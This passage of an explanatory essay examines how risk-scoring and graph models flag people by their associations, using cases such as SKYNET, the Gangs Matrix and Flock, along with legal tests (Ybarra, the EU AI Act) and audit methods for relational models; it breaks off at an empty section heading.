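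In 2021, about two-thirds of the people on the Matrix were in its lowest harm band. By that December it held 1,933 people, about half its 2017 peak. The police, citing concerns that it affected some groups disproportionately, closed it on 13 February 2024 (Jacques, 2024, *MPS to decommission Gangs Violence Matrix*). They replaced it with the Violence Harm Assessment, which scores people by the harm of the violence they are involved in, whether or not it is gang-related.

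### Labels that come from ties

Flagging people for their associations can also create the pattern that later seems to justify it. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's million customers are money mules, each customer has ten contacts, and mules are no more likely than anyone else to know each other. The bank finds all 1,000 mules. It then flags one in 20 of their 10,000 contacts, about 500 people, only because they know a mule, and nearly all of them are innocent.

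A classifier trained on these flags will learn that customers with a money mule among their contacts are flagged about 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for everyone else. Having such a contact appears to multiply the risk by 50, but it provides no information about who launders money.

The Chicago police ran a similar risk when they judged their list by arrests. In 2016 they said it contained 80% of the people arrested in connection with shootings that year. If officers look for suspects on the list, that percentage will rise even if the list has no predictive value. The police superintendent said officers did not use it to target people for arrest, which is hard to reconcile with what the police had told Saunders and colleagues about the 2013 version. The police also said that three in four shooting victims were on the list. That is better evidence, because being shot doesn't depend on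 where detectives look, but it doesn't show how many people on the list were never involved in a shooting.

Meituan's fraud labels came from better sources. Drivers and dealers reported suspicious orders, and an older model examined each customer's own purchases, with staff checking a sample of its results. But the reports described groups, with 315 cases covering 5,373 people (an average of 17 per case), so somebody had to decide who belonged to each group.

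The labels for honest customers relied on association more directly. Li and colleagues started with the company's list of trusted customers and added regular customers of 1,000 dealers whose shops had no record of fraud. At these shops, an honest customer could not be mistaken for part of a local fraud ring. The model thus had fewer examples than it might have had of innocent people shopping alongside fraudsters, the group it later got wrong. The researchers do not test whether different labels would have prevented those errors, but this would be worth testing.

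PromoGuardian also spreads suspicion on purpose, first picking out the 1.2% of customers whose pattern of ties is most unusual and then adding people with strong ties to them. With the second step, it found about 86,000 fraudsters instead of 66,000, and the estimated number of innocent people flagged fell from about 11,200 to 8,400. Adding people to a fixed starting set cannot reduce the number of innocent people flagged, so the two versions probably differed in some other way as well. The rise in fraudsters found is still good evidence that strong ties are informative here, because staff checked a sample of the unlabeled groups.

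The additional contacts are harmless as long as they remain predictions. If the company added them to its list of known fraudsters without checking them, the next model would learn from the previous model's predictions, and one mistake could spread from customer to customer.

### SKYNET and the rarity of couriers

A notorious case is the US National Security Agency's (NSA) search for couriers working for al-Qaeda's leaders. *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden and published by The Intercept, describes a 2012 experiment on records from about 55 million phones in Pakistan. The analysts had the phone identifiers of seven known couriers. They trained a model on six at a time and tested whether it could find the seventh.

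SKYNET differs from the other cases because the analysts looked for people whose travel and phone use resembled those of the known couriers, instead of tracing the couriers' calls. Some of the information was still relational. According to The Intercept, the analysis covered people's social networks as well as their movements, and a second presentation mentions whom a traveller calls on arrival.

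The highest-scoring phone to have travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, and his work required him to travel to meet militants and people who knew them. A journalist can make the same journeys and speak to the same people as a courier, and phone records that suggest a meeting took place don't show whether it was for an interview or a delivery.

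Couriers are also extremely rare, so even a very accurate model would mostly flag other people. Let *π* be the base rate, *s* the share of people with the trait whom the model flags, and *f* the false positive rate. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}>\frac{f}{s}$$

When set to find half of the known couriers, the model had a false positive rate of 0.008% at best. Across 55 million phones, that rate would produce about 4,400 false alarms. A flag would be more likely right than wrong only if the data contained more than about 8,800 couriers. If there were 100, the model would flag about 4,450 phones, and 50 of them, or about 1%, would belong to couriers.

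PromoGuardian shows how much the share of correct flags depends on the base rate. Its reported results imply a false positive rate of about 0.15%, nearly 20 times SKYNET's. Yet nine in ten of its flags were correct, because about 2% of the customers in its data were fraudsters.

The 0.008% false alarm rate is uncertain because the analysts measured it on 100,000 randomly chosen phones, where it corresponds to only eight false alarms. The estimate that the classifier finds half of couriers is based on just seven couriers. The analysts reached the 0.008% rate by adding training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", keeping only phones with "interesting" travel patterns. Without these examples, the rate was 0.18%, or 99,000 phones across the full population. The false alarms would be concentrated among the minority of people in Pakistan who travel like couriers,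 such as traders, lorry drivers and journalists.

The slides describe an experiment with preliminary results, and they include no claim that a high score led to a strike, or even to surveillance. Some commentators nevertheless concluded that an algorithm was choosing people to kill. A former NSA director had said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and The Intercept notes that phone records often helped to identify targets for drone strikes.

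The agency also did not have to act on all 4,400 phones. Analysts could start with the highest-scoring ones. Of the top 500, 21 were already under surveillance, whereas random selection would have produced 0.64 on average. Jim Treinen, a security researcher quoted by SC Magazine, expected, or at least hoped, that the algorithm had an advisory role and that human analysts made the final decisions. The search also had a reasonable purpose, since tracking a courier's phone had helped the CIA find bin Laden.

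These points make the alarming interpretation less likely, but they do not make the scores reliable. The agency treated its earlier suspicions as confirmation. The 21 phones belonged to people it had already decided to watch, not to proven couriers, and The Intercept reports that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service. Zaidan seems to have been on a watch list before SKYNET scored him. If he was on it because of whom he interviewed, a high score would only have repeated the original mistake. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group told SC Magazine that the algorithm was good but the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation was inadequate.

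### Cars seen together

By 2026, police in the United States could look for associations among cars. Flock Safety sells cameras that read number plates and software that searches the records. The technology has ordinary uses, such as finding stolen vehicles (Greenwood, 2026, *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*). But in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2025) draws attention to a function called "Convoy Search", which finds vehicles that are often seen together. Officers run this search themselves, and Stanley does not show that it raises alerts automatically.

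Being seen together is a weak tie, and regular habits can create it between strangers. Suppose 200 commuters drive past the same camera every working day, each at a random moment within the same ten minutes. Any two of them will pass within a minute of each other on 19% of days. Over 20 working days, a typical driver will pass within a minute of about five of the others on at least eight days each. If one of those five is a drug dealer, the driver may seem to have a criminal associate.

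A careful search would require the cars to appear together in several unrelated places, which would eliminate most of these coincidences. It would still flag colleagues, relatives and neighbours who travel together, so an investigator would need to find out why they do. Starting from one car already linked to a crime is also much safer than searching every car in a city, because the base rate of criminal involvement is likely to be higher among the cars that travel with it.

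The stops that journalists have documented so far were prompted by drivers' routes rather than their companions. An Associated Press investigation by Tau and Burke (2025), *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, found that a US Border Patrol algorithm flags vehicles by where they came from, where they were going and which route they took. Agents may then ask local police to find a reason to stop the driver. *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026) describes similar stops elsewhere, including one of a woman on a road trip whose travels an officer called suspicious. Laperruque (2026) reports in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* that the Department of Homeland Security also has teams that flag people for stops based on their financial activity.

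These systems flag people by resemblance, as SKYNET did, and put the same kinds of innocent people at risk. Alek Schott drove from Houston to a town near the Mexican border in 2022, stayed overnight, met a colleague and went with her to a business meeting. On his way home, sheriff's deputies stopped him at the Border Patrol's request, held him for more than an hour and found nothing. Federal agents knew about the hotel and the colleague, but his trip still looked suspicious to them. He sued, and in 2026 a Texas jury sided with him.

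Accounts differ on how often such stops find anything. The deputy who stopped Schott said after the search that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". A former Border Patrol agent told Tau and Burke that he had found contraband in 85% of cases once he learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another part of the agency knew of no successful seizure based on number-plate patterns alone. The agency has not published how many drivers it has had stopped, so outsiders cannot calculate how many had done nothing wrong.

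## From a risk score to a judgement about one person

Suppose a bank gives Ana a risk score of 12%, and the score is correct in the sense that 12% of customers who receive it launder money. That figure is a rate for the group, and Ana herself either launders money or does not. To apply it to her, the bank has to assume that she does not differ from other customers with that score in any relevant way, and its own files usually contain some reason to doubt that.

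### Which group to count

Every person belongs to many groups with different rates. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which group to use the reference class problem. Gil's probability of being flagged, for example, was 1.8%, 12.5% or 30%, depending on what the bank knew about his contacts.

Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, gives the example of Karl, a student about to sit a statistics exam. Suppose Karl has failed 10% of his other exams, and 40% of the other students fail statistics. Both figures are reasonable estimates of his risk, but each ignores the information behind the other. Even Karl's own failure rate over many attempts at statistics might not measure his risk before the first one. If each failure lowers his confidence, that rate depends partly on how his early attempts happen to go. Dawid sees the same difficulty in criminal careers, where one offence may make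 the next more likely.

Adding contacts to a model does not solve the problem, because it only places the person in a different group. A bank might have 1,000 customers, 120 of them money mules. One model scores customers by whether they have a flagged contact, and another by whether they quickly send on the money they receive.

| Flagged contact | Sends money on quickly | Customers | Mules | Score from contacts | Score from payments |
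|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50 | 36 | 24% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 150 | 12 | 24% | 5% |
| No | Yes | 150 | 44 | 9% | 40% |
| No | No | 650 | 28 | 9% | 5% |

Both models are calibrated, which means that among people with the same score, the share who are mules equals that score. For example, 200 customers get 24% from the contacts model, and 48 of them are mules. Ana, who has dealt with Ben but keeps most of her money, belongs in the second row. The contacts model gives her 24% and the other model gives her 5%.

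A model that used neither fact would give everyone 12% and would also be calibrated. A model that used both would give Ana 8%, because 12 of the 150 customers in her row are mules. Of the four figures, 8% is the best for prediction because it uses the most information. But it is still the rate for a group, and another fact could change it. Perhaps Ben is her landlord, and hardly any of the customers who pay rent to a mule are mules themselves.

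The figure may never settle down as the bank adds more facts. Dawid calls the limit it would approach "deep" risk, and finds little evidence that it exists. The data would run out long before anyone could check. Twenty yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,048,576 possible groups, which is more groups than customers at a bank with a million. Ana would soon be alone in her group, where the share of mules is either 0% or 100%. A graph neural network that takes in her payments and those of all her contacts can still give her 8%, but that figure comes from customers the model treats as similar to her, rather than from people exactly like her. A differently designed model might treat other customers as similar.

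### Which scores the data can rule out

Data can still show that a score is wrong. Both models are calibrated overall, but each gives scores that are too low for a group it doesn't take into account. Among customers who send money on quickly, the contacts model gives an average score of about 13%, although 40% of them are mules. The payments model makes a smaller error for people with flagged contacts, giving them an average score of 14% when 24% are mules.

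Dawid extends this check to every group an examiner could pick out using the available information. A forecaster gives a probability for each person in a long series, and in each such group the average forecast should match the share of people who have the trait. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass the check in every group, their forecasts must converge as the series continues. Group frequencies can therefore narrow down individual scores a great deal.

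But they do so only in the long run. The bank could change Ana's score from 8% to 80%, leave everyone else's alone, and still pass every test on an endless series of customers. Dawid concludes that the method gives no definitive risk for any single person. He also notes that no forecasting procedure is guaranteed to pass. He would still place some trust in a forecaster with a good record, and he suggests that a statute could fix which characteristics a court's risk assessment should use. This would make the scores easier to check but would leave out some of what the court knows about the person.

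Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, define a version of the test for limited data and limited computing power. An auditor receives a randomly chosen person together with an outcome. The outcome is either what really happened or the result of a lottery that uses the model's score as the probability. The model passes if no auditor in a chosen set can tell the two apart by more than a small margin:

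$$\left|\Pr\left[A(i,o_i^{*};\tilde p)=1\right]-\Pr\left[A(i,\tilde o_i;\tilde p)=1\right]\right|\le\varepsilon$$

Here *i* is the person, *o\** the real outcome, *õ* the outcome of the lottery, *p̃* the model, *A* an auditor who answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, and *ε* the margin. Suppose the auditor answers yes whenever the person is a mule who sends money on quickly. In the bank's records, 8% of customers are mules of this kind. If a lottery assigned the outcomes using the contacts model's scores, only about 2.6% would be. The contacts model therefore fails unless the margin is more than five percentage points.

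A model that passes may still be wrong about everyone. Dwork and colleagues imagine that half of a population is certain to have some outcome and the other half certain not to, but that no feasible calculation can determine which half a person belongs to. A score of 50% for each person then passes every feasible test, although nobody's probability is 50%. Similarly, the 150 customers in Ana's row may each have had an 8% chance of laundering money, or 12 of them may have been certain to do it and the others certain not to. The records would look the same in both cases, so nobody can determine Ana's own probability from them.

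More access lets an auditor rule out more models. Dwork and colleagues consider four kinds of auditor: those who see only outcomes, those who also see the scores, those who can request a score for anyone, and those who can read the program. They show that a model may have to be far more complex to satisfy the last two kinds. They take this as a scientific reason to let auditors query risk-assessment software instead of giving them only its past predictions.

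### The gatecrashers

An 8% score may be too low to act on, but a high score does not remove the difficulty. In *The Probable and the Provable*, Cohen (1977) imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid and 501 climbed over the fence. The organisers issued no tickets and have no evidence of who paid. They sue one spectator for the price of admission. A civil claim usually succeeds if it is more likely true than false, and the probability that this man climbed the fence is 50.1%. By that standard the organisers should win, and they should also win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid. Cohen thought this unjust, and concluded that legal proof cannot be a matter of ordinary mathematical probability.

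The problem remains if we change the numbers. If 990 people had climbed the fence, many of us would still hesitate to hold one spectator liable because of a headcount. Yet we might accept the word of a witness who saw him climb, even if such witnesses are right only 80% of the time.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, explained the difference in terms of causation. If the witness is right, seeing the man climb the fence caused her to say that he did. The headcount has no suitable causal connection with what this particular man did. Thomson argued that a court needs evidence with such a connection before it holds someone liable.

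The bank's records of ties and past behaviour cannot show whether evidence about a contact meets her requirement. Ben's conduct is a cause of Ana's if he taught her to forward stolen money, but not if the two were merely alike. Proof that Ana passed on money stolen from a particular victim would meet the requirement, because it would exist only if she had moved the money.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, replaced the causal requirement with a counterfactual one, sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if its holder would not have held it had it been false. If the spectator had paid, the witness would probably not have said that he climbed in, but the organisers' headcount would have been almost the same and they would still have sued him.

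The three philosophers argued that courts should value sensitivity for its effect on incentives, not for its own sake. If a headcount were enough to win the case, the spectator would lose whether or not he had paid, so he would have less reason to pay.

Evidence from contacts usually fails this test. The contacts model gives Ana a score of 24% whatever she does with her own money. She could lower the score if she stopped dealing with Ben, but she has no reason to unless she knows he is a mule. Evidence from contacts can pass the test when the tie is part of the offence. If the payment between Ana and Ben was itself the laundering, Ana would not have had that tie if she were innocent.

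Schauer (2003), in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, denied that a sharp line separates statistical from individual evidence. A court believes a witness with good eyesight, a clear view and no grudge because such people are usually right. Applying this generalisation to one witness is much like applying a generalisation about spectators to one spectator. On this view all evidence is statistical, although we seldom know a witness's error rate as precisely as we know the headcount.

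Refusing to use statistics can also lead to more mistakes. If 990 of the 1,000 spectators climbed the fence, holding everyone liable would produce ten wrong verdicts, all against people who had paid. If the court instead relied on one witness for each spectator, and each witness had an 80% chance of being right, it would reach about 200 wrong verdicts. About 198 of those would let off people who had climbed, and only about two would go against people who had paid. Whether the witnesses are an improvement depends on how much worse it is to punish the innocent than to let off the guilty.

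If Schauer is right, there is nothing inherently wrong with judging Ana partly by Ben. The bank should ask how strong the pattern is, how well it was measured and whether better evidence is available. An 8% score would be weak evidence because 8% is low, not because it is statistical. This seems correct, but the difference that Enoch and his co-authors identified remains. A witness and a headcount can have the same error rate, yet only the witness's account would probably have changed if the man had paid.

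The disagreement matters less for deciding whether to investigate someone than for reaching a verdict. Thomson, like Enoch and his co-authors, was writing mainly about verdicts. Their arguments do not rule out the bank using Ana's contacts to decide whether to look at her payments, and those payments could provide the kind of evidence they wanted.

### A right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, propose a legal right for people whom a model fits badly. An organisation could not presume that an accurate model suits the person it is about to judge. Before harming that person, it would have to take reasonable care to rule out that they are an exception, with more care required when the possible harm is greater.

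Cen and Raghavan give special attention to automated rules because these can repeat a mistake at scale. A job applicant whom one employer underrates may do well with another, but if many employers use the same software, it may reject the applicant every time. They also stress that exceptions are hard to predict. A model may misjudge someone because people like them were rare in its training data, because it was too simple, because conditions changed, or because nobody recorded the fact that set them apart.

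An organisation would have to consider how much relevant information the model has about the person, how uncertain the prediction is and how much harm the decision could do. More information can help, but it does not always make a prediction more certain. Cen and Raghavan describe a medical model that compares each patient with similar past patients. Adding the patient's height and weight for every year of life makes the comparison more specific, but leaves fewer similar patients. Likewise, matching Ana to customers with the same pattern of contacts leaves fewer customers to compare her with.

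Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect records. Cen and Raghavan imagine a court that must decide whether to confine a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will commit murder. However much the court knows, too much of what will shape the child's conduct has not happened yet.

At a score of 8%, there are 11.5 innocent customers for every mule. Applying a measure to all of them is worthwhile only if the benefit of applying it to a mule is more than 11.5 times the harm of applying it to an innocent customer. A phone call to ask about a payment might meet that condition, but closing the account might not, because it could leave someone unable to collect their wages. Cen and Raghavan do not offer a formula like this, and they leave the measurement of harm to other work.

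A person could invoke the right without proving that the model was wrong. If a judge denies bail because a defendant might not return to court, nobody will find out whether the defendant would have returned. A judge who decided by coin toss would sometimes be correct but would still treat the defendant unacceptably. People also could not escape a decision just by calling themselves exceptions, since a model may make mistakes without violating the right.

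Cen and Raghavan would shift much of the burden of proof to the organisation. In their suggested procedure, the person first shows that the organisation neglected information, uncertainty or harm. The organisation can reply that doing better would have taken significant resources or done disproportionate harm to others. The person can then propose a practical alternative.

Cen and Raghavan criticise the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison after consulting a risk score produced by a secret method. Loomis argued that this violated his right to an individualised sentence. The state's Supreme Court rejected his challenge, partly because he could have denied or explained the information about him used in the score. Cen and Raghavan object that the court relied on the model's accuracy, an average over many defendants. Loomis could correct his own record,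 but he could not easily check the training data or show that the model suited him.

Cen and Raghavan accept that it is usually impossible to know in advance who the exceptions are, because anyone who knew could correct the model. In practice, "excluding the possibility" that Ana is an exception would therefore require the bank to show that it had enough relevant information about her, and enough certainty, for the action it planned to take. It would not require the bank to be completely certain. The right would be a useful protection, but some innocent people would still suffer from decisions made with proper care.

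### Nearness to suspects in American law

American constitutional law already limits what the police may infer from the company a person keeps. In March 1976, police had a warrant to search a tavern in Aurora, Illinois, and its bartender, whom an informant had accused of selling heroin. They frisked all of the dozen or so customers. An officer felt a cigarette packet in Ventura Ybarra's pocket, returned a few minutes later, took it out and found six packets of heroin inside.

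In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the police searches of Ybarra were unconstitutional. It held that police who know only of someone's "mere propinquity" to suspected criminals do not, "without more", have probable cause for a search. The police needed probable cause "particularized with respect to that person", but they knew only that Ybarra was in a public bar when its bartender was thought to have heroin for sale. They also had no reasonable belief that he was armed, which could have justified a frisk for weapons.

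Ybarra did have heroin, so the suspicion was right. The search was still unlawful because the police didn't know enough to justify it when they began. This is close to Cen and Raghavan's distinction between a wrong prediction and an unjustified decision.

Three of the nine justices dissented, and FindLaw reproduces their opinions. Chief Justice Burger argued that officers who enter a small tavern known for drug dealing, "something quite different from a ballroom at the Waldorf", should not have to assume that its customers are harmless. In statistical terms, he thought the police had chosen a group with a high enough rate of danger, while the majority wanted a fact about Ybarra himself.

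The words "without more" allow association to count alongside other evidence, and the Court later gave it considerable weight. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car carrying three men and arrested all of them. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Court import*, the justices thought it reasonable to infer "a common enterprise among the three men", who seemed to know one another. The Court sensibly distinguished sharing a small private car from being in a public tavern, but that distinction does not show which of the men knew about the drugs. *Pringle Case's New Notion of Probable Cause* argues that the decision gave police significantly more power to arrest people for mere association.

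Courts have not settled how these rulings apply to large databases. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* concerned a warrant for the location records of every phone within 150 metres of a robbed credit union during one hour. On 29 June 2026, the Court held that the police conducted a search when they obtained a user's location records from Google. It left the appeals court to decide whether each step of the warrant had probable cause and was specific enough. The appeals court will therefore have to consider how much the police may learn about people whose phones were merely near a crime.

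These constitutional limits apply to the state. A private bank that closes Ana's account because of Ben does not need probable cause.

### The European ban on predicting crime from profiles

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits supplying or using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence, if the assessment is "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their "personality traits and characteristics". Freshfields explains that the aim is to judge people on their actual behaviour.

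The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, where it means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or behaviour. A score that used only a person's contacts to predict whether they would offend would seem to fit. The first Chicago list would not, because it predicted who would die by homicide rather than who would commit it.

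The article makes an exception for systems that "support the human assessment of the involvement of a person in a criminal activity", provided that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". The word "already" means the facts must come before the system's contribution. If investigators have traced stolen money to Ana's account, they may use software to help assess her role. The exception does not apply if all they have is a score derived from her tie to Ben.

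It is less clear when a tie is itself such a fact. A transfer of stolen money from Ben to Ana is directly linked to a crime, even if she did not know where the money came from, but an old friendship between them is not. The Act's preamble also says that the ban does not affect systems that use suspicious transactions to assess the likelihood of fraud by businesses. But the ban's wording is not limited to the police, so a bank that scores private customers for money laundering cannot assume it is exempt.

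The main limit on the ban is the word "solely". Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban applies only when all its conditions hold at once, which sets a high threshold. Crime-prediction systems that fall outside the ban are classed as high-risk, which brings other duties. A police force might try to avoid the ban by adding one objective fact to a score that still depended mostly on contacts. This should work only if the fact made a real difference to the assessment, since otherwise the ban would lose most of its effect.

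The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission issued guidelines on it, which Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* describes as non-binding. An organisation that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the Future of Privacy Forum calls supervision and enforcement highly fragmented, so authorities in different countries may disagree about what the ban covers.

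## Testing whether a model relies on associations

A regulator cannot tell from a model's list of inputs whether a person's score came from their own conduct or from their contacts. The model may not use every input it receives, and a person's own record may contain information about their contacts. The regulator can learn more from four tests, each of which needs a different kind of access.

| Test | What the auditor needs | What to report |
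|---|---|---|
| Train a second model without ties | The training data and the means to retrain | The difference in performance, and how many people get a different decision |
| Swap people's contacts | The ability to score invented cases | The share of decisions that change, in each direction |
| Rewire the ties | The whole network and the model | The change in the share of flagged people found and in the false positive rate |
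| Split the errors | Past decisions, and the labels of people and their contacts | The false positive rate for innocent people with and without a flagged contact |

### Training a second model without ties

The auditor trains one model with ties and another without them, then compares their performance on people who were not in either model's training data. If the first does better, the ties contain useful information that the personal records lack. Both models need equally careful tuning. *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks* (2024) found that a well-tuned neural network that did not use the graph matched most graph neural networks on four common benchmarks, though a substantial gap remained on two citation networks.

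The answer also depends on the choice of graph-blind model. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026) compared ways of finding illicit Bitcoin transactions in a public dataset. GraphSAGE, which uses ties between transactions, reached an F1 score of 0.689. A neural network without ties reached 0.549, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.821. Ties therefore seem to help if GraphSAGE is compared with the neural network, but to hurt if it is compared with the random forest. Neither of those two models was graph-blind, however, because 71 of the 165 inputs for each transaction summarise the transactions next to it. An auditor would have to remove those inputs as well.

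Information from the test period can also leak into training. In an earlier draft, Maganti reported a score of 0.807 for a random forest that used both the original inputs and GraphSAGE's output. GraphSAGE had processed the test period's transactions during training, and when Maganti hid them, the score fell to 0.699. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) acknowledges a similar weakness. It computes graph statistics from all transactions before splitting the transactions at random into training and test sets. That design can show whether ties help to find more transactions in a known fraud ring, but not whether they would help to find a new ring.

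Information about ties between accounts can greatly improve detection when the crime is a pattern of payments. In *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026) tested models on five million synthetic bank transfers. They measured average precision, roughly the share of alerts that are right, averaged over different cutoffs. Their best graph neural network scored 64.9%, while a tree-based model without message passing between accounts scored 38.5%. A more conventional graph network of similar size scored only 34.2%, so a poor result for one graph model does not show that the ties are uninformative. The data somewhat favour graph models, because the simulation builds in laundering patterns such as money moving in a circle.

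A model can use ties even if it performs only as well as a version trained without them. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues found that graph neural networks use ties even when the labels do not depend on them. Two models that are each 95% accurate on 1,000 people make 50 errors each, and if the errors fall on different people, the models disagree about 100 people. The auditor should therefore count disagreements as well as errors. Models with identical inputs also disagree somewhat when training starts from different random weights, so the auditor has to train each version several times to see how much disagreement is due to chance.

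### Swapping contacts

The second test works on the finished model. The auditor keeps each person's own record, gives them another person's contacts, and counts how many decisions change. If *f* is the model's decision, *x* a person's record, *N* their contacts and *j(i)* the person whose contacts person *i* receives, the flip rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i,N_i)\neq f(x_i,N_{j(i)})\right]$$

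Hugo, the honest customer with four mule contacts, had an average of 68% under the simplest graph neural network, which put him over the 50% cutoff. With four honest contacts and the same record, his average would be 20% and the model would clear him. A model that used only his own record would give the same decision in both cases.

A model can depend entirely on contacts and still have a low flip rate. In the population of a million customers with ten contacts each and a 1% base rate, the rule "flag anyone with a flagged contact" marks 7.8% of customers. This rule uses only contacts, but if everyone received the contacts of a random customer, only 14.3% of decisions would flip, because most people would have no flagged contact before or after the change. Among the people the rule had marked, however, 92% would no longer be marked. The auditor should report flips in each direction separately,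 as *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) does in a related test that changes a person's sensitive attribute instead of their contacts.

The test can also miss dependence on contacts if the person's own record reflects those contacts' behaviour. Suppose the record includes the number of payments that Hugo received from newly opened accounts. That number came from his old contacts, but it stays the same when the auditor replaces them. A changed decision also does not prove that the original was wrong. If the payment between Ana and Ben was the laundering, swapping Ben for someone else removes evidence of what Ana did.

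### Changing a sensitive attribute

Fairness researchers use a related test for attributes such as race. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership affects adjusted to match. Early versions for network data changed only the person's own attribute. The survey *Fairness in Graph Mining* (2022) gives the usual measure, which is the share of people whose predicted label differs after this change.

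Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, objected that this leaves out the contacts. A bank's decision on a loan could depend on the race of the applicant's friends, and race can also affect where people live and whom they know. They call a model fair only if

$$P\left((Z_i)_{S\leftarrow s'}\mid X,A\right)=P\left((Z_i)_{S\leftarrow s''}\mid X,A\right)$$

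for every person *i*. Here *Z* is the list of numbers by which the model represents that person, *X* and *A* are the observed records and ties, and *s′* and *s″* are any two ways of assigning the sensitive attribute to everyone in the network.

A network of *n* people has 2ⁿ such assignments, so Ma and colleagues tried three, putting none, half or all of the people in one group. They used data on 18,876 American defendants released on bail, with race as the sensitive attribute. The table compares two standard models with NIFTY, an earlier fairness method that changes people's attributes but not their ties, and with GEAR, which Ma and colleagues developed. The last column is the difference between the racial groups in the share of people who received the positive prediction.

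| Model | Decisions that changed | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 13.2% | 83.8% | 7.5 points |
| GraphSAGE | 8.8% | 85.4% | 8.6 points |
| NIFTY with GraphSAGE | 1.3% | 82.3% | 4.7 points |
| GEAR | 0.3% | 85.2% | 5.8 points |

GEAR almost eliminated the changes with hardly any loss of accuracy, but most of the gap between the groups remained. A model can therefore pass this test and still treat the groups differently on average.

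The experiment provides little evidence about friends or associates, because ties in the bail data link defendants with similar criminal records and demographics. *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (2024) found that a neural network that ignores ties performs about as well as GCN on the semi-synthetic datasets common in this research, so the ties in those datasets may add almost nothing to performance. Nobody knows what a defendant's record and ties would have been if the defendant had been of another race, so Ma and colleagues calculated them from a simple causal model that they assumed, although they report generally consistent results with other causal models.

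Later work has focused on this weakness. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) argues that the invented cases behind NIFTY and GEAR are unrealistic. It describes a counterfactual as a case with a different sensitive attribute but the same label and similar features. An auditor could look for such cases among real people. *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* (2026) instead generates whole networks in which the sensitive attribute no longer affects who is tied to whom. That also requires a causal model of how ties form, which ordinary network data cannot supply.

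### Rewiring the ties

To rewire a network, the auditor picks two ties at random and exchanges their ends. Among the six bank customers, Ana–Ben and Dev–Fay could become Ana–Fay and Dev–Ben. Ana still has three contacts and Ben still has two, but they are no longer tied to each other. The auditor skips exchanges that would duplicate a tie or connect someone to themselves, and continues until the ties are thoroughly mixed. This method preserves each person's number of ties because that number can be informative by itself, as it was for money laundering.

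An auditor who uses the original model to score everyone again on the rewired network learns whether that model depends on who the contacts are. Ness and colleagues also changed ties after training, for a different purpose. To test the data rather than the model, the auditor can train a new model on the rewired network. If it does as well as the original, the real ties offered this kind of model nothing useful beyond their number.

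Accuracy is a poor measure of the change. In the population with ten contacts each, the rule that marks anyone with a flagged contact finds 97% of flagged customers, with a false positive rate of 6.9%. After rewiring, 1% of everyone's contacts are flagged on average, so the rule marks 9.6% of both flagged and unflagged customers. It can no longer distinguish the two groups, but its accuracy has fallen only from 93.2% to 89.6%.

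In *No Metric to Rule Them All*, Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025) trained graph neural networks on 13 standard datasets, using the original ties, no ties, every possible tie and random ties. They also replaced the data attached to each point. They ran the best model for each version 100 times and compared the distributions of scores to reduce the influence of lucky runs. Only three datasets gave the results expected if both the ties and the other data were useful. On a set of protein structures, models trained with random ties beat those trained with the real ones. The task was to classify whole networks, so the results do not apply directly to scores for individuals.

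Maganti reports a similar reversal for Bitcoin transactions. GraphSAGE scored 0.290 with the real ties, 0.316 with none and 0.380 with shuffled ones. Two problems weaken the paper's conclusion that the real ties are actively harmful. First, the 0.290 is close to the 0.294 that GraphSAGE scored when it could see the test period's transactions during training. When it could not see them, it scored 0.689, and it did better with the real ties than with none. Second, the shuffling kept only the total number of ties, so it changed how many ties each transaction had as well as where they led. One transaction originally had 473 ties, which random shuffling would have spread out.

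Besides removing the link between a person's label and their contacts' labels, even careful rewiring breaks up families and groups of colleagues who all know each other. A model that used such groups would give different scores after rewiring even if it never used anyone's label. The auditor can reduce this problem by exchanging ties only within a town or an age group, but the test then can't detect reliance on whatever the exchanged contacts have in common.

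### Splitting the errors

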